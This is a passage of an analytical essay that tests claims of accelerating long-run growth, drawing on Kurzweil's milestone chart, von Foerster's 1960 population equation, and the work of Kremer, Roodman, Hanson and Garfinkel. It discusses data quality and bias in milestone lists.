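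### Events

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known chart of events for *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicts a profound transformation of human abilities, the "Singularity", in 2045. For each milestone in the history of life and technology, he plotted how long ago it happened against the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line, with shorter waits between more recent milestones.

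Kurzweil presented the chart as a combination of 15 independent lists. Theodore Modis, the physicist who compiled the data, rejected that description in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He had collected 14 lists. One came without dates, which he added himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. A third was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. The fifteenth list was the average of 13 of the others.

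A list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov is a better answer to the worry about independence. According to *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, he compiled it without reference to Kurzweil's list, and it fits a very similar curve, which reaches infinity around 2027.

The journalist Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the book appeared. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Drum extended it to the month before his post and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about once a week. Kurzweil replied by email that a line on such a chart should not be extended, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot run into the future. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) repeated that these charts were meant only to show that change had accelerated in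 the past. For forecasting, he preferred a chart with calendar dates along the bottom.

His reply gives up the chart as a forecast. It leaves open whether the chart is good evidence even about the past.

### Why milestones fall on a line

Suppose that one important event has happened every year throughout history, with no acceleration. Someone now compiles a list of milestones and includes fewer of the older events, because records are lost or because distant centuries are hard to tell apart. If an event's chance of making the list is one divided by its age in years, an event from 1,000 years ago has a one in a thousand chance.

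The list will contain, on average, as many events between 100,000 and 10,000 years ago as between 1,000 and 100 years ago. From any milestone, the average wait until the next one on the list is half the milestone's age:

average gap = age ÷ 2, so log(gap) = log(age) − log 2.

This is a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. The gaps between listed events shrink from 50,000 years to 50, although events happened at a constant rate throughout. The rule measures age back from the compiler's own time, so a compiler in AD 1500 or 3000 BC would have drawn the same line, ending in their own day.

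Real lists look much like this. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) dates 14 milestones from the control of fire to AI. The last column below shows the gap after each milestone divided by the milestone's age.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone | Gap as share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of fire | 700,000 | 400,000 | 57% |
| *Homo sapiens*, speech | 300,000 | 200,000 | 67% |
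| Rock art | 40,000 | 29,930 | 75% |
| Farming, first cities | 10,070 | 4,620 | 46% |
| Classical thought | 2,536 | 1,121 | 44% |
| Renaissance, printing | 487 | 287 | 59% |
| Modern physics | 97 | 46 | 47% |

For all 11 milestones from fire to modern physics, the share lies between 44 and 75 per cent, while the ages shrink by a factor of about 7,000. The chart doesn't show whether events really crowded together towards the year 2000 or came at a steady rate, with compilers remembering the older ones less well, because either would produce this pattern.

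Some of the apparent acceleration seems to come from how people remember the past. Modis counts farming and the first cities as one milestone, though most archaeologists date them thousands of years apart. Modis also combines the wheel and writing, but lists nuclear energy and the Internet separately, 46 years apart. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2007), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, found that the intervals between notable events over 40,000 years seemed to shrink towards zero within a few decades. Schmidhuber asked whether this was just a by-product of the way people allocate memory to the past. He nevertheless extrapolated, and expected the next radical change by 2015 and the convergence between 2030 and 2040.

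Panov's list does not remove the doubt, because two people who never met can share the habit of dividing recent history more finely than earlier history. That habit would produce roughly this kind of curve, one that reaches infinity within a generation of the compiler's own time.

The acceleration could still be real. Stone tools survive well, and archaeologists find handaxes of broadly similar design over more than a million years, so at least that technology changed very slowly. But the evidence for this comes from the tools, and the straight line adds little to it.

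### Modis's slowdown

Modis makes the opposite forecast from much the same milestones. He holds that everything that seems to grow exponentially is following an S-curve, which steepens at first and then levels off at a ceiling. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he calculated that the exponential version of the trend implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. He later reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that an exponential trend would have brought new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he had seen none.

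Modis has also had to adjust his own curve. Modis (2022) expected the next two milestones around 2033 and 2078. By 2026 he had added AI to the list at 2023, ten years ahead of that schedule, and moved the following milestone to about 2050. Someone else could have listed a milestone in 2008 or 2015, such as the smartphone or deep learning (the method behind most current AI), because only the compiler's judgement decides what is important enough to include.

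S-curves are also hard to use before growth has visibly slowed. In 2012 Modis repeated an earlier forecast that Internet use outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18 per cent to a ceiling of 33 per cent in ten years. He thought a second wave might follow after a decade of slow growth. Growth barely paused, and by 2024 about two-thirds of the world's people were online.

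The problem with memory affects Modis's slowdown as much as Kurzweil's acceleration. Modis assumes that all milestones are equally important and measures the complexity each one adds as one divided by the time until the next. If old events drop off the list, this measure rises towards the present. It may then level off because nobody can yet tell which recent events will matter, so we would expect such a list to show a peak "around our times" in whatever century it was made.

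### Choosing the scales

How steady or sudden a history looks depends on the scales of the chart. Suppose a quantity has always grown at the same percentage rate, doubling every thousand years. The three usual kinds of chart show it like this:

| Vertical scale | Horizontal scale | What steady percentage growth looks like | What a straight line means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Calendar dates | Flat, then a steep rise just before the chart ends | The same amount added every year |
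| Logarithmic | Calendar dates | A straight line | The same percentage growth every year |
| Logarithmic | Years before the present, logarithmic | A steep rise that flattens towards the present | The same multiplication each time the distance to the present halves |

The log-log chart is the least intuitive of these. It gives equal width to the period from 16,000 to 8,000 years ago, when the quantity doubles eight times, and the period from 200 to 100 years ago, when it grows by only 7 per cent.

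Kevin Kelly, whose essay prompted Kurzweil's 2006 reply, was partly right. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he argued that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn Kurzweil's chart in 1800 and concluded that the Singularity was happening then. On ordinary scales, any steady percentage growth gives that impression whenever the chart is drawn, as in the crowded corner of the Our World in Data chart. The table shows that he was wrong, though, to say that exponential growth gives a straight line on a log-log chart. Franklin would also have needed his own list of milestones. If he had taken Modis's list and deleted everything after 1800, the line would have bent near the end, because the last few gaps would have been too long for events so close to 1800.

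Morris uses the log-log chart in a more defensible way. He told 80,000 Hours that an ordinary chart of his index shows almost nothing until about 1800, while a logarithmic vertical scale reveals slow exponential growth going back thousands of years. To cover millions of years, he uses logarithmic scales on both axes, and says this makes it obvious that the growth rate has risen.

That inference can be sound for a quantity such as energy per person. Steady growth would flatten towards the present on such a chart, so a line that stays straight indicates a rising growth rate, provided the early estimates are good. The inference is less reliable for the gaps between milestones, because the compiler's choices alone can produce a straight line.

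### Which unit suits which claim

Calendar years suit claims about how recent settled life is or how long people spent evolving as foragers. For claims about what human life has usually been like, it is better to count births or total years lived, and on those measures the typical human life was lived in a farming society. Lifetimes are the natural unit for Toffler's worry that change comes faster than people can adjust.

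A claim that growth has sped up should rest on a quantity, such as population or output, that we can estimate at every date without deciding which events were important. The best chart plots this quantity on a logarithmic scale against ordinary calendar dates, so that a rising growth rate appears as an upward bend and the present has no special place. Milestones can illustrate the claim, but they shouldn't count as separate evidence for it unless whoever listed them used a rule that treats old and new events alike.

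The choice between years and births matters most when someone turns the timeline into a probability. A year chosen at random from the last 300,000 has less than one chance in a thousand of falling in the industrial period, while a person chosen at random from everyone born in those years has about one chance in six of having been born in it.

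## Testing for acceleration with one continuous curve

Only two quantities have estimates reaching back ten thousand years or more: population, and gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. Several researchers have fitted a single equation to one of these histories and found that growth gets faster as the world gets bigger. The most famous equation, from 1960, predicts that the human population will reach infinity on 13 November 2026. As of October 2026, the population is roughly 8.3 billion. The equation had matched two thousand years of estimates, and economists have since found good reasons for its shape, so it matters why it failed.

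### Where the long-run figures come from

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer compiled a population series that later researchers have largely reused. His figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). They rest mainly on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses after 200 BC, and on archaeology and anthropology before then. The three oldest figures in Kremer's series come from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey, who multiplied an assumed population density by an assumed inhabited area. For 300,000 BC, he multiplied 0.012 people per square kilometre by 85 million square kilometres to get about a million people.

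Newer figures for this period aren't necessarily better. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) replaced Deevey's numbers with more recent ones, including Kenneth Weiss's estimate of half a million people. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, found that Weiss's density and area multiply to 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that his paper contained an error, and Roodman went back to Deevey's figures.

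The early output figures are weaker still. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated world income per person, but before 1820 he covered only a few dates, the earliest being AD 1. Brad DeLong (1998) extended the series to one million BC. From roughly 1850 to 1950, population growth had risen linearly with income per person, so he used Kremer's population growth rates to estimate earlier incomes. Roodman objects that this relation comes from a time when extra output was starting to make people richer, whereas for most of history it had mainly fed more people. DeLong's results also disagree with Maddison's later estimates, in which average income slipped from $467 to $453 a year between AD 1 and 1000 rather than rising from $404 to $494.

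Roodman assumes that everyone lived on $400 a year in 10,000 BC and before. To fill the gaps between Maddison's dates up to 1500, he assumes that income moved with population. Between 10,000 BC and AD 1500, his estimate of population grows 110-fold, while his estimate of income per person grows only 1.6-fold. So for most of the record, "output" is little more than population multiplied by a constant, and a curve that fits one will nearly always fit the other.

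The economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2023) argued in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years* that many of McEvedy and Jones's figures are little more than guesses, and that the pair often inferred a population from their view of how the local economy was doing. An economist who uses the figures to study growth is therefore partly recovering McEvedy and Jones's opinions. Published world totals rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy because, as Roodman notes, their compilers copied and adjusted one another's work. HYDE, a database built for climate modelling, gives an uncertainty of 75 per cent either way for AD 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC.

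Guinnane's criticism does serious damage to any claim about the exact shape of the curve. It does much less damage to the claim that growth sped up. These are Kremer's average growth rates, with the doubling times they imply:

| Period | Population growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000–10,000 BC | under 0.00073% | over 95,000 years |
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 0.037% | 1,900 years |
| AD 1–1600 | 0.073% | 950 years |
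| 1800–1850 | 0.58% | 120 years |
| 1960s | 2.0% | 34 years |

If the population had grown as fast before AD 1 as it did in the next sixteen centuries, only about 115,000 people would have been alive in 10,000 BC. McEvedy and Jones estimate 4 million, which would have to be too high by a factor of 35, far more than even HYDE's wide margins of error allow. But their series is too coarse to show whether growth followed a smooth curve or a series of steps. It gives 190 million people for both AD 200 and AD 400, and 360 million for both 1200 and 1300.

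### A growth rate that depends on size

Write y for population or output, and suppose its growth rate depends only on how big it already is:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here s sets the general pace and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is zero, the growth rate is always s, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is below zero, growth slows as y gets bigger. If B is above zero, growth speeds up, and y reaches infinity at a finite date. To see why, take the quantity y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. Under the rule above it shrinks by the same amount, sB, every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount each year must reach zero eventually. Call that date T. At any earlier time t,

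y^(−B) = sB(T − t), and so y = (sB(T − t))^(−1/B).

As t approaches T, the expression in brackets goes to zero and y goes to infinity. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before it. With B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in the example of two economies at the start of this history. With B = 0.55, it takes 68 per cent as long.

Karnofsky's story of eight people whose ideas feed 205 gives one reason why B might be above zero. Kremer turned the same story into a model with three assumptions. Output depends on technology, people and a fixed amount of land. People have children until income per person falls to the level at which the population stops growing. And each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are.

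The last assumption matters because inventing an idea takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population. Better technology then supports more people. If a third of output goes to the owners of land, a 1 per cent improvement supports about 3 per cent more people at the same income. The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, so B = 1.

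B falls if inventions get harder to make. Kremer shows that if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, B drops to about two-thirds, which still leads to infinity. But growth can also speed up forever without reaching infinity at any date, as it does in an earlier model by Ronald Lee on which Kremer built. With data this rough, evidence that growth accelerated doesn't support a particular T.

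### The forecast for November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, reached the equation from a different direction. They were electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, and they started from the way biologists modelled fruit flies in milk bottles. Flies compete for food, so their growth slows as the bottle fills. People can communicate and cooperate, which might allow a bigger population to grow faster. To test this, the engineers collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, discarding any that seemed to be copies of others, and fitted the curve

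population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of almost exactly 1, so the population doubles roughly every time the number of years left before the fitted date halves. That date has a margin of five and a half years either way, and choosing a Friday the 13th within that range was presumably a joke. The paper's subtitle made the forecast conditional on the population growing as it had in the previous two millennia.

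| Date | Curve, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.04 |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.07 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.08 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

At first the real population grew faster than the forecast. In 1960 it was growing by about 2 per cent a year, against 1.5 per cent on the curve, and by 1975 it was 13 per cent larger than predicted. But its growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, while the curve's growth rate kept rising and overtook it in the 1970s. The population fell below the curve only in the mid-1990s. Anyone checking only the totals would have thought the equation was doing well for thirty years, although growth had stopped accelerating within a decade or so of its publication.

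If growth depends on population size, it makes sense to measure how far a forecast goes beyond the evidence in doublings. Von Foerster and his co-authors measured it in years, and thought their forecast was safe because they had to extrapolate "only 4 percent beyond our last point of observation". On their curve, the population doubles about five times between AD 1 and 1960, and about six more times between 1960 and the start of 2026, so in doublings the extrapolation was longer than the record it was based on.

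The fit to the past was also less impressive than it looked. Von Foerster and colleagues reported a typical error of 7 per cent against 24 population estimates, but their curve gives about 95 million people at AD 1. McEvedy and Jones put the figure at 170 million, which is at the low end of the usual estimates. The curve's close fit to the 24 estimates therefore doesn't show that it is close to the true population.

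They wanted population control. They argued that technology would always keep people fed, so their great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death rather than starve. They called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to keep families at just above two children. The world has since come close to that number without one. Births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites.

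### Kremer's two tests

Kremer plotted the growth rate of population against its size, which requires no end date or logarithmic time scale. He fitted a straight line to 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with 0.52 percentage points more annual growth (standard error 0.03). The line passes almost exactly through zero, as his simple model predicts, and accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. Using only the data after 200 BC hardly changes the slope. When he gave long periods more weight, because their averages are less erratic, the line accounted for 62 per cent of the variation.

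He also estimated B from the data. The estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the weighting and on whether the series ended in 1960 or 1980, and he advised taking them "with a grain of salt".

Kremer points out that random errors in the population figures would work against him. If someone underestimates the population at one date, growth from that date looks too fast, which makes small populations seem to grow quickly. That is a good reply to random error, but Guinnane's complaint is that the errors come from rounding and from the compilers' own views of economic history, and nobody knows which way those bias the result.

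A deeper problem is that population and technology could both have accelerated for some other reason. Kremer concedes that a variable growing exponentially at a suitably chosen rate explains the data well enough to make population redundant, though he doubts that any obvious economic variable grew like that. Even so, the history of the world is only one case, so it can't settle whether more people caused more invention.

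His other test therefore compares places that had no contact. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island, which lies between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. If these regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people, and so more inventors, and their technology should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World did have the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

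The ranking holds despite considerable uncertainty in the numbers. By McEvedy and Jones's figures, the Old World had nearly five people per square kilometre in 1500 and the Americas had less than half a person. Many later estimates put the Americas at 50 million people or more, which raises their density above one person per square kilometre but doesn't change the order. The chance of five regions matching the predicted order at random is 1 in 120.

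But larger regions also contain more climates and more species worth domesticating, and Jared Diamond has argued that Eurasia's east–west orientation let crops and techniques spread along similar latitudes. Either advantage could have put the regions in the same order even if inventions didn't depend on the number of inventors. The comparison makes it more likely that population size matters, but it doesn't show how much, so B could be 1, a half or something smaller.

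### Roodman's curve with chance built in

Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to forecast with the same equation but treat uncertainty properly. The earlier fits describe one inevitable curve with errors around it. In his model, chance events affect the course of later history, so an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years and shift everything afterwards. He could then calculate the probability of each level of GWP at each date, given the previous level.

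His results depend on how far back the data go and on whether he uses every year after 1950 or roughly one in ten.

| Data start | After 1950 | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | Yearly | 0.52 | 2060 |
| 1,000,000 BC | Every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BC | Yearly | 0.43 | 2073 |
| 10,000 BC | Every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 |

Roodman mildly prefers the last version, in which B has a standard error of 0.05 and the year a standard error of 8. It avoids assuming that the same rule held before people had language, and its ten-year gaps keep short-term ups and downs out of a long-term estimate. In the version that starts earliest and uses yearly data, our ancestors of a million years ago have a 98 per cent chance of never taking off. He says that either humanity was very lucky or the model leaves out something important, as it surely does.

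*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* restates the forecast in finite terms. The model gives a 50 per cent chance that GWP will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043. At that rate the world economy doubles in under three years.

Errors in the ancient data have little effect on the projected date of the explosion. When Roodman shifted the early figures down by HYDE's margins, the median moved only from 2047 to 2050, and when he shifted them up it moved to 2043. The recent data matter much more. With the series cut off in 2000, the median is 2031, which is 31 years after the data end. With data up to 2019 it is 2047, which is 28 years after, so the projected explosion came only three years closer in 19 years.

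He puts the probability that output will never explode, starting from 2019, at about 1 in 10^69. This holds only if the equation is right, and it doesn't fit the past two centuries well. Putting his preferred estimates into the earlier formula, with s = 0.000147 and output in billions of 1990 dollars, gives the following growth rates.

| Date | Growth rate from the formula | Average growth that followed |
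|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 0.16% | 0.04% (to 1000) |
| 1820 | 0.56% | 0.84% (to 1870) |
| 1960 | 2.2% | 5.0% (to 1970) |
| 2010 | 6.0% | 3.6% (to 2019) |

The formula is too high for the first millennium, too low for the Industrial Revolution and the post-war boom, and too high now. Roodman found the same pattern when he fitted the model only to the data available before each date and calculated how likely the next observation was. Growth in the first century of industrialisation was surprisingly fast, and growth since 1960 has been surprisingly slow. The misses come in runs, which suggests they aren't random, and his statistical test for this also counts against the model.

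Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite. He notes that the equation ignores, among other things, the energy available on Earth and people's ability to change how much they invest when circumstances change. He still takes the result seriously as a sign that output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that growth might destroy something it depends on. In a simulation where production uses up natural resources, output shoots upwards and then collapses to zero. Given both possibilities, he concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

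He also thinks that the steadiness of modern growth, rather than acceleration, needs explaining. Standard growth theory produces steady growth only by assuming that some input, such as population or technology, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the theory. If every input depends on output, growth almost always speeds up or dies away.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Kremer gave much of the explanation in 1993. In the fuller version of his model, population takes time to respond to better technology. Technology eventually improves so quickly that births can't keep up, and income per person starts to rise. If richer people choose to have fewer children, population growth then slows and the approach to infinity ends. Roodman follows Oded Galor in explaining that choice: new technology made education more valuable, so parents put more into each child and had fewer children.

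More output therefore stopped leading to more people, which broke the loop from people to ideas to output and back to people. Output has risen nearly ninefold since 1960, but population has risen far less. On Kremer's straight line, a world population of 8.3 billion should be growing by more than 4 per cent a year, but it is growing by less than 1 per cent.

One reading of this history is that the economic explosion had always depended on a population explosion, so both stopped when birth rates fell in the 1960s. Roodman's figures partly support this. GWP grew by 5.0 per cent a year in the 1960s and 3.6 per cent in the 2010s, and slower population growth directly accounts for a little over half of the difference.

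The rest of the slowdown is harder to explain by falling birth rates. Output growth slowed in the 1970s, when children born into the smaller families of the late 1960s were still at school, so a shortage of young inventors can't have been the cause. The world's population has also kept rising, to 2.7 times what it was in 1960. In Kremer's simplest model, that should have made technology improve 2.7 times as fast, but it didn't. In the United States, income per person has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, with little sign of speeding up.

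Economists usually resolve this by supposing that new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In a model by Charles Jones, which Kremer discusses, the rate of technological progress then depends on how fast the population is growing, not on its size. A constant number of inventors makes slower and slower progress, so steady progress requires ever more of them. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that the lack of acceleration since 1880 is unsurprising under such models, yet they still produce faster-than-exponential growth whenever extra output leads to extra people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, likewise argues that this kind of theory, combined with the fall in birth rates, can explain both the 10,000 years of acceleration and the 150 years of steady growth in the richest countries.

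Roodman fairly objects that if progress depends on population growth, American income growth should have slowed, because the country's population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. Jones argued in 2002 that Americans made up the difference by getting more education and moving a growing share of workers into research. Neither can continue indefinitely, so on his account growth in the richest countries should eventually slow. This seems to me the better explanation of why growth has been steady, but it relies on several trends offsetting each other for a very long time.

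### A pause or an ending

Growth has stalled before and then recovered. World population barely grew between AD 200 and 400, fell in the fourteenth century, and stood still between 1600 and 1650. Roodman thinks it is hard to rule out that the past two centuries of steady growth are another such interruption. Kremer, whose data end in 1990, found only weak evidence of a break around 1970.

Two things count against treating the present slowdown as a pause. First, Kremer points out that the earlier setbacks came from wars, epidemics and the fall of dynasties, after which survivors had land to spare and the population recovered. The present slowdown comes from rising incomes, and more income seems unlikely to reverse it. Second, the years since 1960 have brought no lasting acceleration, though they contain a fifth of all the doublings of output since 10,000 BC in Roodman's series. They are only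 about half a per cent of that time, but if size drives growth, doublings are a better measure than years of how long the slowdown has lasted.

The failure of the 1960 forecast therefore refutes the idea that the size of the world economy or population alone determines its growth rate. Any explosion date found by extending the curve, including 2047, relies on that idea. The long acceleration before 1960 still happened, and the loop is still a good explanation of it. But a reason to expect the loop to start again has to come from something other than the curve, such as Karnofsky's suggestion that AI could take the place of the missing people.

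Perhaps a single curve was never the right description. Roodman's formula gave estimates that were too low for a century and a half after 1820 and too high for most of the time since. We would expect this kind of error from fitting one smooth curve to a few separate eras, each with its own growth rate.

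## Testing for acceleration with separate eras

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) models two million years of world output as a few eras of exponential growth with rare jumps between them. In the model, the growth rate rises only at the changes from foraging to farming and from farming to industry.

### Hanson's three eras

Hanson used his own modification of DeLong's output series, with 54 data points. His simplest version adds several exponentials together:

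world output = a₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + a₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + a₃ × 2^(t/D₃) + …

Each D is a doubling time, and each a sets a starting size. A fast-growing term can start tiny and make no visible difference for thousands of years, but eventually it overtakes the slower ones. The growth rate of the total is the average of the terms' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output, so it stays near the old rate until the new term becomes a sizeable part of the economy, and then climbs to the new term's rate.

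Three terms fitted badly, because a plain sum makes the Industrial Revolution too sudden. A fourth term with a doubling time of 58 years solved this, but Hanson couldn't match it to any known way of life. He preferred to keep three eras and add a number that sets how gradual each changeover is:

combined output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old era and y is the output of the new one. If a is 1, this is the plain sum. If a is large, output follows whichever of x and y is bigger, so the switch is abrupt. If a is close to zero, the two eras blend over a very long time. Hanson's fit gave an a of 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. He suggests that farming was abrupt because it competed with foraging for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

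| Era | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Growth during the era | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 480-fold | n/a |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 190-fold | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | over 590-fold by 2000 | 144 times |

Hanson (2000) rounds these figures in the abstract of the December 2000 version, where each era multiplies world output by a few hundred and grows a hundred times faster than the one before.

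By his measure, the model's average error is 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in 2004. But the model has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has only three, so the model should fit better whether or not it is true.

The last row of the table gives a doubling time of 6.3 years, which means growth of over 11 per cent a year, a rate the world economy has never come close to sustaining. Hanson's explanation is that the world is still in the middle of a slow changeover, which makes the model testable. His fitted values imply that growth should have risen from about 3.9 per cent a year in 1960 to 5.0 per cent in 2000 and 5.5 per cent in 2020, but it fell after the 1960s. DeLong's series includes an allowance for new kinds of goods, so its growth rates aren't strictly comparable with other estimates, but the predicted direction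 of change was still wrong.

Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. World output grew 37-fold in his series. The sum of four exponentials came close, predicting 35-fold growth, while the version he prefers predicted only 22-fold and put the start of industry's dominance at 2060. He finds it reassuring that his preferred version's fit to the pre-1900 data gave an industrial doubling time of 6.4 years, almost the same as its fit to all the data. But the two fits share most of their data, and nobody has yet observed growth at that rate.

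### The forecast of a next era

Hanson extrapolates by assuming that the next change will resemble the earlier ones. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 2,300 days. Dividing it by 246, the speed-up at the start of farming, gives a doubling time of 9 days, and dividing it by 144, the speed-up at the start of industry, gives 16 days. An economy that doubled every 16 days would become about seven million times larger in a year.

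His third comparison starts with animals. The largest animal brain doubled in size roughly every 34 million years over the past 550 million years, and foraging output grew about 150 times as fast. Applying this ratio gives a doubling time of 15 days.

He estimates when the next era will begin by counting doublings. Output doubled 8.9 times because of foraging and 7.6 times because of farming. Industry had passed both numbers by 2000, so by this count the next era should have begun in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next era begins in 2072. A different way of counting gives dates between 2067 and 2120.

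Hanson makes his forecast conditional on taking the model seriously, on faster growth being possible, and on the next change resembling the previous ones. In May 2000 he concluded that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. A later wording, quoted in Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth*, has "could see", and the December abstract says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era with a doubling time measured in days. Econlib (2004), an economics blog, quoted a bolder passage in which he called the forecast "remarkably precise" and gave a doubling time of seven to sixteen days, within about seventy years.

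The precision comes from the particular fit he chose.

| Version | Next doubling time |
|---|---|
| Announcement, June 1998 | 1 month to 4 years |
| Sum of four exponentials, 2000 | 18 days to 4 years |
| Preferred version, 2000 | 9 to 16 days |
| Later magazine article | 1 week to 1 month |

The first row comes from *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a mailing-list message. The last comes from *Economics Of The Singularity*, his article for a general audience in IEEE Spectrum. The article gives the new doubling time as a week to a month, which is a slip. Its own figures, a world economy that doubles every 15 years and a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, give three weeks to three months.

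### How much two transitions can support

Three eras provide only two transitions. If the two speed-ups are random draws from a single bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, the standard 95 per cent range for a third draw runs from a halving of the growth rate to a speed-up of almost 70,000 times. The doubling time could then be anything from 12 years to under an hour.

Adding the brain-growth comparison as a third draw narrows the range to 40 to 760 times, or roughly eight weeks to three days. Nearly all the precision therefore depends on counting the evolution of animal brains as an earlier economic era. Hanson says that brain growth isn't directly comparable with growth in world output.

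The foraging era's growth rate is also uncertain because it depends on two early population figures, 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. The first is a genetic estimate of "effective" population, the size of an idealised population with the same genetic diversity. This can shrink while the real population grows, for instance when one group wipes out and replaces another. The second is Weiss's doubtful estimate, though his density and area figures imply 9.65 million people. If that is right, the population more than halved before farming began, so there was no steady foraging growth for farming to speed up. About 85 per cent of the era also came before *Homo sapiens*.

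Another series, Kremer's population figures, implies a doubling time of about 1,650 years between the first farms and 1600, and speed-ups closer to fifty- or sixtyfold. If an economy that doubles every 20 years sped up fiftyfold, it would double about every five months, which would still be astonishing.

Roodman's more basic objection is that the model has no theory behind it. Taken literally, it implies that every later revolution was already under way two million years ago but was too small to notice. In the four-term version, the industrial term doubles every 15 years and becomes the largest in 1903. Before about 1400, it amounts to less than one person's output.

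Hanson does suggest some causes. A new way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or people may get more chances to discover one as the economy grows. He also notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, which suggests, "though only weakly", that networks of specialists drove the industrial era. These guesses are reasonable, but they don't explain why the next speed-up should be a hundredfold rather than threefold. In IEEE Spectrum, he says the most likely cause of another jump is machines that can do most human mental work, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. That argument is based on how economies work and would be just as good without the fitted eras.

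### Garfinkel's case against a smooth acceleration

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the governance of AI, doubted that the early record shows any clear pattern. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he tested the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, his name for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. In Kremer and Roodman's equation, this means that B, which measures how strongly growth responds to size, equals 1.

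Garfinkel argues that fitting the equation to the whole record can't test this. In a world with no growth before 1700 and steady 2 per cent growth afterwards, the fit would give a B well above zero, even though the growth rate had jumped only once. Everyone agrees that growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, so a useful test has to rely on earlier data.

He therefore started with Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC and added later dates one at a time. B didn't become significantly greater than zero until the data extended to about 1750. With data up to 1700, it was somewhere between −0.2 and 0.5. When he gave longer periods more weight, B was above zero for most of the record, but mainly because of a single observation covering 10,000 to 5000 BC. Without that observation, the result disappeared.

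He puts little weight on these results because the data are so poor. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. The results also depend heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. With McEvedy and Jones's estimate of 170 million, the growth rate roughly doubled after that date. With PRB's 300 million, it fell slightly, from 0.043 to 0.037 per cent a year. A constant growth rate from the first farms until 1600 therefore looks quite plausible if PRB's estimate is used, but impossible with McEvedy and Jones's.

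Garfinkel also looked at newer population estimates based on radiocarbon dating. Archaeologists count the human remains, pieces of charcoal and other deposits dated to each period, correct for the loss of older material, and treat the total as a rough guide to population. Many of the resulting graphs show a large, concentrated burst of growth in one region, followed by a level or falling population. Archaeologists often link these bursts to the start of intensive farming in the region. Average growth over the few thousand years around a burst was about as fast as the usual estimates for AD 1 to 1500, which doesn't fit well with a steady rise in the growth rate.

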